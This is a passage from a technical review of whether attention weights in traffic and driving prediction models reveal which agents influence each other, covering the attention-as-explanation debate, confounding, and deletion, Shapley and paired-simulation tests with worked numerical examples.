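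The choice to use rollout depends on whether the graph should include indirect influence, such as the influence of the first car in a braking queue on the last.

Hazard and colleagues' results show that the choice of layer can greatly change the attention map of a single scene, though it makes little difference over 2,000 samples. In the median scene, the largest change in any agent's normalised score between LaneGCN's two layers was 0.37, while the highest score in the last layer was only 0.165. Across the samples, the scores' correlation with the change in path was 0.524 using the maximum over both layers, 0.498 using the average and 0.512 using the last layer alone.

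### Is a steadier map a truer one?

Attention can shift abruptly from one moment to the next. In one of Leurent and Mercat's scenes, the car has stopped at the junction with its attention on an approaching vehicle that might cross its path. As soon as the vehicle's heading shows that it is turning right, the attention drops and the car accelerates. Whether that vehicle appears to matter therefore depends on the exact moment the attention map shows.

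A sequence of maps can also show who is waiting for whom. In Ma and colleagues' example, a red vehicle stops to let a green one pass. Red's score for green stays high while red waits, but green's score for red falls. A TTC mask could not show this because it has no direction. The example covers four moments of one scene, and Ma and colleagues call for quantitative studies.

Cao and colleagues consider rapid fluctuation a fault. They argue that people shift their attention slowly when they do so deliberately, and that the vehicles which matter to a driver seldom change their behaviour suddenly. They therefore add a penalty in training for changes in the attention weights:

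penalty = Σ_t Σ_i √( Σ_j (α_ij(t) − α_ij(t−1))² )

This formula does not quite match the argument about speed, because it penalizes a sudden switch no more than a gradual one. Suppose a target's whole weight moves from one car to another. In a single step, the penalty is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. Over ten equal steps, each step adds √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141, which again totals 1.41. But if the weight switches across, back and across again, the penalty is 4.24. The penalty therefore discourages flicker but allows a single abrupt change like the one in Leurent and Mercat's scene.

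Cao and colleagues tested whether the penalty improves the weights by simulating scenes in which they knew which cars influenced each other. In one, two cars swap lanes and must take account of each other, while 20 other cars drive straight on and don't affect the swap. The model with the penalty predicted the paths better than the same model without it, and about as well as a version given the correct weights. In the plotted examples, it also gave more weight to the correct car than an earlier attention model did.

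The steadier map was also more accurate here, but the test favours steady maps. Each of the two cars should give all its weight to the other throughout, so the correct weights incur zero penalty. In Cao and colleagues' other simulated scene, where one car follows another that may stop, the car that matters never changes either. They also reduced prediction errors on real traffic from INTERACTION, where the correct weights are unknown.

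Steadiness in an attention map is useful evidence only if the influence was steady too. A map that always points to the wrong car is also steady. When a driver's situation changes within half a second, a faithful map has to change just as fast.

### Gradients on the edges

Researchers can calculate how the output responds to each edge of the graph instead of combining attention weights by hand. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a very small change in the edge's strength. It accounts for everything between the edge and the output, such as value vectors and later layers. Researchers can also calculate it for a single candidate path, which rollout doesn't allow.

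A plain gradient can miss an important edge. Suppose a car's predicted speed falls from 10 m/s to 8 m/s as the strength of an edge rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 8 m/s up to the edge's actual strength of 1. The gradient at strength 1 is zero, even though the edge lowers the predicted speed by 2 m/s.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along the way from a baseline to the actual value. If w is the set of edge strengths, w′ the baseline and F the output, the importance of one edge is

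IG_ij = (w_ij − w′_ij) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w_ij (w′ + s(w − w′)) ds

In the example, the gradient is −4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is −2, so the method credits the edge with the full 2 m/s reduction. The result depends on the baseline, and the calculation uses graphs with half-strength edges, which may never have occurred in training.

Carrasco and colleagues applied this method to SCOUT, which connects agents within 20 m of each other. They show four scenes:

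- at a quiet T-junction, the only important edge links a truck and the car in front of it
- at another T-junction, the strongest edge links a cyclist and a car behind that wants to turn right
- at a crossroads, the edges among three vehicles matter while one of them gives way
- near a zebra crossing, two cyclists, two pedestrians and two vehicles approach at once

They report that a plot of the attention weights looks similar, but give no figure for the agreement. Two methods that agree on four scenes may still differ on many others.

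Both T-junction scenes seem easy to interpret apart from the second scene's links to parked cars, which also appear at the zebra crossing. Carrasco and colleagues believe that the network treats parked cars as the edge of the road, which would be useful because SCOUT receives no map. If so, the parked cars do have a real influence in the model, but the network uses them to infer the shape of the street. The links could also come from spare attention weight. Deleting the parked cars and supplying the road edge in some other way would help separate the two explanations.

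### Attention as explanation in 2025 and 2026

New studies still present attention weights as explanations of a model's output, despite a long dispute over whether they are. In *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025) predict when aircraft will land at Incheon airport in South Korea. Their average error is 38 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for the best method that treats each aircraft separately. To explain the model, they plot the attention weights of one target aircraft in each of two scenes, layer by layer.

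In both scenes, the target gives most of its weight to itself in the first layer and more to other aircraft in the second and third. Most of these aircraft have similar landing times to the target, but one does not. Kim and colleagues suggest that controllers were lengthening that aircraft's route, which could also delay the target. This is plausible, but a reader could find a similar reason for almost any aircraft in a busy approach. The weight on that aircraft also comes from the second layer, so it may not reflect the aircraft's own track.

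Kim and colleagues mention similar observations in other cases and write that the method needs more extensive validation. They propose comparing the weights with air traffic controllers' eye movements, which would test whether the map resembles human attention but not whether the predicted landing time depends on the highlighted aircraft.

Jahan (2026), in *Graph Attention Networks for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision Dynamics at Unsignalized Intersections*, analysed far more cases, with 24,627 events at four junctions without signals. In each event, a driver at a stop line either accepts a gap in the traffic or waits. The network has two attention layers, with four heads in the first and one in the second, and the analysis uses the weights from the second layer.

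Three patterns appeared at all four junctions. Closer agents had higher weights, with rank correlations between weight and distance of −0.10 to −0.38. The agent with the highest weight was more often a pedestrian or cyclist when the driver waited than when the driver accepted the gap (27.0% of cases against 10.8% at one T-junction). That agent moved faster, on average, when the driver accepted the gap.

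Consistent patterns are better evidence than two selected scenes, but these patterns may reflect who is in the traffic more than how the network uses that information. If pedestrians are more often nearby when drivers wait, they will more often have the highest weight even if the network assigns weights at random. Comparing the 27.0% with the share of pedestrians and cyclists among all nearby agents would show whether they get the highest weight more often than they would by chance.

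The graph also connects only agents within 10 m of each other. Jahan notes that at the T-junctions, vehicles in the stream the driver has to cross are rarely that close when the driver decides. The graph therefore often has no direct link between the driver and the vehicle whose arrival determines the gap, and the analysis ranks the surrounding agents without that link.

Neither study deletes an agent to see whether the prediction changes. Jahan's comparison of models suggests such a test would be worthwhile. At one T-junction, the graph network had a 0.793 probability of ranking an accepted gap above a rejected one. A network that received only the waiting car's own approach track reached 0.976, so the car's own movement can reveal the driver's decision almost completely.

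## Why a high attention weight does not establish influence

Reading an attention map as a picture of who reacts to whom on the road requires two inferences, and either can fail independently of the other. The first is that if agent j has a large attention weight for target i, the model's output for i must depend on j. The second is that if the output depends on j, the real driver must have reacted to j.

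### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers, mainly in natural language processing, have disputed the first inference since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with one attention layer over the words to classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain the output, the weights should rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance do, and moving the weights to other words should change the output.

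They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and the gradient and 0.30 between attention and deletion. Attention and deletion therefore agreed on which of two words mattered more in about 65% of pairs. The gradient and deletion generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

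These networks were recurrent. They read the text word by word, so each word's vector already held information about the others before attention was applied. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that treats each word separately, τ for the gradient rose to about 0.65. The first attention layer of a traffic model is more like this simpler network, because each vector summarises one agent's own track, while later layers are more like the recurrent one.

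In the second test, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the network gave most weight to the word "waste". Moving that weight to "was" did not change the output. They found such alternatives for many texts, though rarely for the records of diabetic patients, where a few words determine the answer.

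Different attention weights that give the same output are easy to find. Suppose an attention layer sets the target's acceleration as a weighted sum of values from three cars, and those values are −1, −2 and −3 m/s². Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give −2 m/s², and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, even though the two maps highlight entirely different cars.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the ranking test but rejected this one. A trained network computes its weights from the input, whereas Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text. Finding other weights that give the same output doesn't show that the map is wrong about the network that produced it. In the three-car example, a network with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 ignores the middle car, even if another network could get the same result using only that car.

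Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to copy the original's outputs with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, although the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. But these scores come from a different network, so they don't show that the original network's output depended on those words.

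Another of their tests would be easy to apply to traffic models. They trained the network with all attention weights fixed at equal values, and on two news datasets the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped these datasets because attention weights that a network doesn't need can't explain much. If a traffic model predicts paths just as well with equal weights, we can learn little about its predictions from its attention map.

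They also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model's output depends on. A map that highlights a pedestrian at the kerb is plausible because a human driver would look there, but only a test on the model can show that it is faithful.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran such a test on text classifiers. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the rest of the network. This nearly always changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random weight did. However, in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, zeroing either weight left the predicted class unchanged. One likely reason is that many texts contain several passages that are each enough to classify them.

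Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, removing items in order of gradient changed the class in fewer steps than removing them in order of attention weight for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

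Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and similarly conclude that attention can suggest what matters, but that researchers have to intervene on the network to confirm it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the objection that different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. It also repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention is one possible explanation among several. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that combines attention with stronger evidence by multiplying each weight by its gradient if the gradient is positive.

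Recent experiments have found that some important inputs receive little attention and some unimportant ones receive a lot. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a network for a number theory problem. The network takes numbered coefficients as inputs, and coefficients 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when the researchers altered the network's internal values for one input at a time, coefficient 31 had the largest effect, though it received almost no attention, and coefficient 11 wasn't in the top ten.

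A clear attention pattern can also mislead. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026), which studies the same broad type of model as CCDiff, finds that a head whose attention traces an object's path isn't necessarily responsible for planning that path. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that an attention pattern with almost no effect in several models that process images and text is essential in another, Gemma-4.

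There is also evidence that attention weights can be faithful. *CVTA* (2026) presents a forecasting model for irregular time series and concludes that its attention weights are faithful, based on a test that sets the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, then does the same for the three least attended. This test is fairly easy to pass, because removing three large weights usually changes a layer's output more than removing three small ones. Still, attention may well be faithful in some models, and the earlier results don't rule that out.

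The most direct evidence for driving comes from *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which tests a self-driving model based on PlanT 2.0, a network that plans from a list of surrounding objects. The paper compares several attention-based measures with each object's effect on the car's driving in more than 80,000 synthetic scenes. Attention missed some objects that mattered and highlighted others that had little or no effect. The error rates may differ in a traffic generator, but the result shows that the problem found in language models can also occur in driving models.

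### Routes that the map leaves out

Even a faithful map of one attention layer would describe only part of a traffic model, because other heads and layers also carry information. CCDiff has further paths for information besides these.

The value a target receives from another agent includes that agent's velocity relative to the target. For a parked car, this is the target's own velocity with the sign reversed. The network could therefore be using a large weight on a parked car to obtain the target's own speed, which it could get equally well from any other stationary object.

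Information about other agents may bypass the attention layers through the road map. CCDiff receives the map as an image, which a separate network, ResNet-18, converts into features. If the image shows vehicles as well as lanes, information about every agent can reach every target through it, regardless of which agents the attention mask blocks. Lin and colleagues describe the image only as a map and don't specify whether it includes vehicles, so this is worth checking in the code.

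Collision guidance definitely bypasses the map. It adjusts the steered agents' actions using an objective based on distance. In the simplest version, the objective is to reduce the distance d between agents i and j, at positions p_i and p_j:

d = ‖p_i − p_j‖

−∂d/∂p_i = (p_j − p_i) / d

The second line is a unit vector from agent i to agent j. It contains no attention weight or mask entry, so guidance pushes i towards j whether or not the graph connects them.

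In the four-car scene, this could push the target towards the leading car, even though the TTC mask removed that car from the target's row. The target's final path would then depend heavily on an agent with no arrow to it. In CCDiff's equations, the graph determines only which agents to steer, not which others to steer them towards.

In closed-loop simulation, influence can also pass between agents over successive plans. An agent with no arrow to the target can change a third agent's path in one plan, and the target can react to that third agent when the model replans half a second later.

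### From the model to the road

Even if a test shows that an agent influences the model's prediction, the agent may not influence the real driver. Suppose cars A and B wait side by side at a red light and set off together when it turns green. In recordings, A's start is a strong sign that B is starting too, so a model that doesn't receive the state of the light will use A's track to predict B's. Deleting A changes the prediction for B, but B's driver was reacting to the light and would have set off anyway.

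Statisticians call the light a confounder, a common cause that links two events even if neither affects the other. Suppose the light has turned green in half of the recordings, and both drivers always obey it. Then

P(B starts | A starts) = 1

P(B starts | do(A starts)) = 0.5

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here it means making A start whatever the light shows, for instance by instructing a test driver to go. A's start is then unrelated to the light, so B starts in half of the cases, as it would if someone made A wait. A does not influence B in the world, but a model trained on recordings learns the first probability.

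Giving the model the state of the light would help, but A's movement remains useful for prediction if the detected state is sometimes late or wrong. Other common causes, such as an approaching siren, may not be in the data.

Ahmadi and colleagues motivate CRiTIC with an example in which one car follows another until their routes part. The front car influences the rear car's speed, but the shared lane is a confounder that makes their paths similar whether or not one driver affects the other. Until the junction, "the rear car follows the front car" and "both cars follow the lane" predict the same path. Recordings in which the cars take different routes can separate these explanations, but more data from before the junction can't. If the model has learned that the rear car follows the front car, deleting the front car may change the rear car's predicted turn, even though the real driver chose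 the route independently.

Jost and colleagues found that attention weights differed between training runs, which is another reason for caution. The recorded drivers are the same in every run, so the differing weights can't all correctly show who influenced those drivers.

### CCDiff's definition and its formula

Lin and colleagues define their graph in terms of conditional independence. The arrow from agent i to agent j is absent if and only if

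a_j ⊥ s_i | s_−i

Here a_j is agent j's future action, s_i is agent i's history, and s_−i is the histories of all the other agents, including j. The condition means that once we know the other histories, i's history adds no information about what j will do. This is close to Granger causality and has the same weakness, which is that it can mistake a shared cause for influence. If two cars respond to a traffic light that isn't in the data, car A can have an arrow to car B even when the calculation is perfect.

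CCDiff's formula doesn't test this condition. The product of the TTC mask and the attention map can miss real influence, as when it leaves out a leader at a steady speed. It can also indicate influence where there is none, as when it links two drivers at a blind crossing who haven't seen each other.

The definition and the formula also differ in scope. Independence is a property of a probability distribution over many scenes, while the formula gives a new graph for every scene and moment. In a single recorded scene, each history has one fixed value, so there is no variation from which to judge whether an action depends on it. To define influence in one scene, we would have to ask what would happen there if agent i's history were different.

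The definition also has a problem when two histories are almost the same. Suppose cars 1 and 2 drive side by side ahead of the target, with their speeds always equal, and the target's driver matches the speed of car 1. Each car's history adds nothing once we know the other's, so under the definition neither car has an arrow, even though the driver is following car 1.

In real traffic the two cars' speeds would differ slightly. Suppose they typically differ by 0.1 m/s, and the target's speed typically differs from car 1's by 0.5 m/s, independently of the difference between the two cars. A model that copies car 1 then has a typical error of 0.5 m/s, and one that copies car 2 has a typical error of √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51 m/s. The definition now gives an arrow to car 1 alone, but the training data barely favour copying car 1 over copying car 2.

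If two cars have nearly equal value vectors, the network can divide attention weight between them in any proportion with almost no change in the output. The random initialization could then determine which car gets the larger weight.

### Guidance as a "do-intervention"

Lin and colleagues write that graph-based guidance "can be viewed as a do-intervention" because it specifies the causal parents of each agent. The guidance intervenes on the model by changing which histories enter the calculation while keeping everything else fixed. But it doesn't change anything for the drivers in the recordings, so it can't show how they would have acted in a different situation.

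Lin and colleagues say that replacing the graph with the identity matrix introduces "counterfactual conditions", but the training target is still the action that the driver took with all the other cars present.

Suppose many recordings show a target car travelling at 10 m/s. In half of them, a stopped car blocks the lane and the target brakes at 2 m/s². In the other half, a car approaches on a side road and the target keeps a steady speed. The graph includes the other car in both cases. If the target's own history is the same in every recording, the prediction from that history alone will, on average, be braking at 1 m/s².

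On an empty road, the driver wouldn't brake at all. The own-history prediction, braking at 1 m/s², therefore describes a driver whose surroundings are unknown rather than one with nobody around. When a stopped car is present, the graph prediction is braking at 2 m/s². The stopped car's real effect is 2 m/s², but the two predictions differ by only 1 m/s². CCDiff's guidance scales up this difference, which isn't the effect of removing the other cars.

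### What a zero can guarantee

A large attention weight does not guarantee that one agent influences another in the model. The agent's value vector may be close to zero, another agent's contribution may cancel it, or a later layer may discard it. A zero in a mask can be much stronger evidence about influence. If information about agent j can't reach the calculation for target i by any route, the output for i can't change when j changes. This follows from the structure of the network and needs no experiment to establish.

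The guarantee requires several conditions:

- **The mask blocks indirect paths.** As the rollout example showed, information about an agent with no link to the target can still arrive through a third agent in two layers. In closed loop, the guarantee also has to cover chains that run through successive steps.
- **The mask acts before the softmax in every head and layer.** Otherwise agent j's score can still change the weights of the agents that remain.
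- **Changing agent j doesn't change the mask.** A leader at the follower's speed has a zero in a TTC mask, but the zero becomes a one if the leader brakes hard enough. The guarantee can therefore cover deleting the leader but not making it brake. In CRiTIC, agent j can also affect the edges between other agents.
- **No other part of the model uses agent j.** This includes the map image, collision guidance and any scaling of the inputs that depends on the whole scene.
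- **The zero is in the network itself.** A figure may omit small weights that the network still uses.

CCDiff doesn't meet these conditions as published, because its formula applies the mask after the softmax and its collision guidance acts outside the graph. A missing arrow in its figure therefore doesn't prove that the agent had no influence in the model.

When the conditions hold, a zero can help an engineer trace an unexplained hard stop by ruling out an agent as the source. It is not evidence about real drivers, who would still brake for each other if a designer set every entry between agents to zero. The zero may also be a fault in the model. In the earlier braking example, a TTC mask with a 3-second threshold that met all the other conditions would prevent the simulated follower from responding for the first 0.87 seconds, however alert a real driver might be.

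## Testing influence by removing or altering agents

Anyone who can run a traffic model can check its attention map by experiment:

1. Run the model on the unchanged scene several times and save the target's predicted paths.
2. Change one surrounding agent, run the model again, and measure how far the target's paths have moved.
3. Compare this displacement with the differences between repeated runs of the unchanged scene.
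4. Repeat for each surrounding agent, and for groups of agents that may have the same effect.
5. Rank the agents by displacement and compare this ranking with the attention map, with distance and with TTC.

The result describes influence in the model, and it takes many scenes to judge a map.

### Delete, alter or cut

Deleting an agent shows whether its presence changes the prediction, but only if the model no longer uses any of that agent's data. Waymo's data includes a flag that marks which of an agent's measurements are valid. Roelofs and colleagues set this flag to false at every time step and checked that each model then ignored the agent's data. Setting the coordinates to zero instead could leave a car standing at the origin of the map. In CCDiff, deleting one agent can also change which others the model selects to steer, so the tester should either switch off collision guidance or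 keep the same agents steered.

Deletion can create scenes unlike any in the training data. If we delete a van that is holding up a queue, the cars behind it appear to wait for nothing, and the model may be responding to that oddity. Roelofs and colleagues found that models reacted more strongly when more irrelevant agents were missing, and suggest that scenes with few agents may be rare in training. Deletion can also miss influence that has already taken effect, because a target that slowed down for the van still has a slow track after the van is deleted.

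Altering an agent's speed or path shows whether the target responds to what the agent does. This is useful for a leader driving at a steady speed, because removing it may barely change the prediction even though its braking would. The edited track has to be physically possible and fit the rest of the scene. If we make a van brake hard and leave the car behind it at a steady speed, we may create a near-collision that is inconsistent with the other tracks. Trying several sizes of change helps, because a response that grows steadily as the van brakes at 1, 2 and 3 m/s² is less likely to be an artefact. Jost and colleagues instead added random noise to the tracks to imitate sensor errors, which tests the model's stability but not its response to a particular manoeuvre.

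Cutting the attention edge leaves the agent in the scene and blocks only its link to the target. The tester sets the pair's score to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head and layer under test. If deleting a car moves the target's path by 1.4 m and cutting its edge moves it by only 0.3 m, much of the car's influence probably doesn't pass through that edge. A network trained with every edge present may respond badly when one is missing, and cutting an edge also raises the other weights in the row.

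Retraining a model without attention can show whether attention helps overall, but not which edges mattered in a given scene. In *MotionLM*, a version trained without attention between the predicted agents produced overlapping paths 38% more often than the full version, so attention helped the model keep agents apart.

### Measuring the change

A simple measure is the distance between the average predicted paths before and after the change. With K sampled paths and T time steps,

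x̄_t = (1/K) Σ_k x_t(k)

D = (1/T) Σ_t ‖x̄_t(after) − x̄_t(before)‖

If the model gives each path a probability, those probabilities replace 1/K.

Comparing only the closest pair of old and new paths would hide large changes. Suppose all six predicted paths brake for a pedestrian. After we delete the pedestrian, five continue at full speed and one still brakes as before. The smallest distance between an old path and a new one is zero, but if the five paths are 12 m further along on average, the mean path has moved by 10 m.

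Accuracy is also a poor substitute for measuring how far the prediction moves. If deleting an agent shifts the prediction from 1 m left of the recorded path to 1 m right of it, the error stays the same. And if the deleted agent influenced the real driver, the recorded path is no longer the correct answer.

Comparing mean paths can also miss differences between two sets of paths. If half the paths turn left and half turn right, their mean can be the same as when every path goes straight. To detect such differences, Roelofs and colleagues divide the road into half-metre cells and count the cells that both sets cross, as a share of the cells that either set crosses. This measure ignores speed and probability. A more complete alternative is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance needed to shift one set of paths onto the other.

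### Setting a noise floor

Many models sample their paths at random, so the mean path moves a little even if nobody changes the scene. If the sampled positions have a standard deviation of σ in one direction, the difference between two independent means has a standard deviation of

σ √(2/K)

With σ = 1.2 m, this is 0.69 m for six paths and 0.17 m for 96. A displacement of 0.5 m would therefore be unremarkable with six paths but clear evidence of influence with 96.

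We can find the floor by running the unchanged scene with 40 different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws), splitting the runs into 20 pairs, and calculating D for each pair. The second-largest value is a reasonable floor, since only one pair in 20 exceeds it. In a scene with 20 surrounding agents, about one would still exceed this floor by chance, so any agent that does should be tested again with new seeds.

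If a model does no random sampling, its floor is zero for any one trained network. Retraining can still change the ranking, so a claim about the model's design, rather than about one trained copy, requires several training runs.

### Removing objects from camera images

In *What Do They See?* (July 2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues removed objects one by one from the input of Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model that combines camera images with language reasoning to plan a car's path. They took the frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. They outlined each object and used an image generator to paint plausible background over it, which gave 3,062 edited images. They then ran the model with three seeds and measured how far the mean path moved.

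| Removed object | Number | Mean displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, although only 119 lights had an identifiable colour. Some rankings made little sense, such as one scene where the most influential object was a tennis racket.

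The results also show that accuracy is the wrong measure of influence. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one for 49% of the objects. Among the quarter of objects with the largest displacements, the correlation between displacement and change in accuracy was only 0.03.

The rankings changed a lot between seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. On average, an object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart. Three random rankings of 15 objects, about the average number per scene, would give a gap of about 7.5 places. The rankings therefore contain some information, but too little to trust the order in a single scene.

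Panda and colleagues take this instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. Sampling noise could also explain it, and they don't report rerunning the unchanged images to measure that noise. They also find that the top object's displacement averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for its scene, but this is weak evidence that one object stands out. If all 15 displacements came from the same exponential distribution, the largest would typically be a little over two standard deviations above the mean.

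Removing larger objects tended to cause larger displacements (r = 0.25), perhaps because these objects matter more or because removing them repaints more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty background would help separate these explanations. The model received only a single still image, with every camera except the front one blanked out. These conditions were the same for the original and edited images, so the comparison is fair, but the same objects could have different effects in normal driving.

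### When two agents have the same effect

Removing a single agent can miss an influence completely. For example, two pedestrians stand side by side in the road, and the model predicts that the car will stop. If we delete either pedestrian, the other still blocks the road and the prediction stays the same. Both pedestrians therefore get an influence score of zero, although together they are the only reason for the stop. Roelofs and colleagues use this case to criticise an earlier ranking method that removed one agent at a time.

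Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians and removed neighbours that individually had almost no effect on a target pedestrian. When they removed more than two of these neighbours together, the target often changed its path.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, deals with this by averaging an agent's effect over every possible combination of the others. Let N be the set of n surrounding agents and v(S) the model's output when only the agents in S are present. The value for agent i is

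φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Shapley value of agent i is the average change in the model's output when agent i is added to the scene. The average covers every order in which the surrounding agents can be added one at a time, starting with none of them present.

For the pedestrians, let v be 1 if the predicted car stops and 0 if it doesn't. Pedestrian 1 arrives first in half of the orders and changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other half, pedestrian 2 is already there and the output stays at 1. So

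φ_1 = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

Pedestrian 2 also scores ½, and the two values add up to the whole effect. Single removal gives zero because it measures only the effect of adding an agent after all the others.

The number of model runs grows quickly. Ten neighbours have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so researchers sample random orders instead. With twenty neighbours, 100 orders require about 1,900 runs. In the pedestrian example, 100 orders would give a standard error of 0.05. However, many of the combinations are nearly empty scenes, so the method depends even more than single removal on how the model handles unusual input.

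The choice of v also matters. Jost and colleagues use prediction accuracy, so their values show which agents improve the prediction rather than which ones change it. To measure influence, v should be a signed quantity such as speed or sideways position. Suppose a cyclist alone shifts the predicted path 1 m to the left, a parked van alone shifts it 1 m to the right, and together they leave it unchanged. If v is leftward position, the cyclist scores 1 and the van −1. If v is the distance moved in either direction, both score zero.

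### Comparing the attention map with the result

The table shows invented results for one scene, in a model that leaves the target out of its own attention row.

| Agent | Attention weight | Displacement when deleted | Distance | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.35 | 0.10 m | 25 m | infinite |
| Crossing car | 0.25 | 1.40 m | 20 m | 1.4 s |
| Leading car | 0.20 | 0.60 m | 12 m | infinite |
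| Waiting car | 0.12 | 0.00 m | 35 m | infinite |
| Cyclist | 0.08 | 0.05 m | 50 m | infinite |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n the number of agents,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by attention and 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4 by displacement. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

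This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 21 of the 120 possible orders of five agents would score at least as well. The agent with the most attention also has little influence. If the noise floor is 0.2 m, the three smallest displacements can't be ranked, and treating them as tied reduces the correlation to 0.34.

Distance and TTC need the same test. Nearby agents tend to matter more, so an attention map can agree with the displacements simply because its weights follow distance. In this example, with the same ties, ranking the agents from nearest to farthest gives a correlation of 0.78, and ranking them by shortest TTC gives 0.79. The attention map would add nothing to these two measures, which can be calculated without the network.

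A tester should score CCDiff's mask, its attention map and the product of the two separately, because the mask alone could account for a high score on the product.

Deletion and insertion tests check the whole ranking. In a deletion test, we remove the agents cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the displacement after each removal. A good ranking produces a large displacement early. If the effects in the table are additive, the attention order gives displacements of 0.10, 1.50, 2.10, 2.10 and 2.15 m, an average of 1.59 m. The distance order averages 1.79 m, and the best possible order averages 1.96 m.

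An insertion test starts without surrounding agents and adds them one at a time, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is good, the prediction soon comes close to the one for the full scene. Both tests are worth running because they can give different results. With the two pedestrians, the deletion curve jumps only when the second is removed, while the insertion curve jumps as soon as the first is added, which shows that either pedestrian is enough to stop the car. Jost and colleagues adapted these tests from image classification but measured prediction error, so their curves also show which agents help accuracy.

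### Paired simulations in closed loop

In closed loop, the test compares two whole simulations, one with the agent and one without. If X and Y are the target's positions in the two runs, the noise in their difference depends on how closely the runs are correlated:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose each position has a standard deviation of 2 m. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two positions in a pair has a standard deviation of 2.83 m. With a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.89 m, and a tenth as many pairs are needed for the same precision.

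Starting both runs from the same seed should create this correlation but often doesn't. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues explain the problem for epidemic models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). Most of these models take all their random numbers from one sequence. Once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number can be used for a different purpose in each run. In a traffic simulation where each car draws one number per step, deleting car 3 gives its number to car 4, car 4's number to car 5, and so on.

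Tying each random number to a particular agent, decision and time step solves this problem. In some of Klein and colleagues' applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten. For a diffusion model, the tester can generate noise for every agent and then discard the deleted agent's noise, so that the other agents' noise stays the same.

With matched random numbers, rerunning the unchanged scene gives exactly the same result, so it no longer provides a noise floor. A better control is to move the target's starting position by a centimetre and measure how far the runs drift apart. Small differences can grow even when no important influence caused them. A speed difference of 0.1 m/s produces a gap of 0.8 m after eight seconds, and if it changes which car goes first at a junction, the paths may end up tens of metres apart. Displacements should therefore be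 reported at several times, next to those from the control.

The timing also helps separate direct influence from influence passed along through other cars. If we make the first car in a queue brake during one step, the other cars can react from the next step on. If the target's motion differs in that next step, the influence is direct, because no other car had changed its motion before then. Later differences may have come through the cars in between. In *MotionLM*, each step lasts half a second, roughly the least time a driver needs to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

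A third simulation can separate direct from indirect influence later in the run. The first car brakes again, but every other car except the target replays its motion from the original run. If the target's path moves by 3 m when everyone can react and by 1 m when the others replay, about 2 m of the effect came through other cars. Rahimi and colleagues use a simpler rule in their simulator, where pedestrians react only to people they can see. They count an agent that changes the target's path as a direct influence if it was visible to the target at least once, and as an indirect influence otherwise.

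### Why conditioning is not intervening

Some models can test influence without deleting anyone, by forecasting a driver's path with and without knowledge of another car's future. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network at Waymo to make both forecasts. To measure how much a path s_A for car A changes the forecast for car B, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

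D_KL = Σ p(s_B | s_A) ln [p(s_B | s_A) / p(s_B)]

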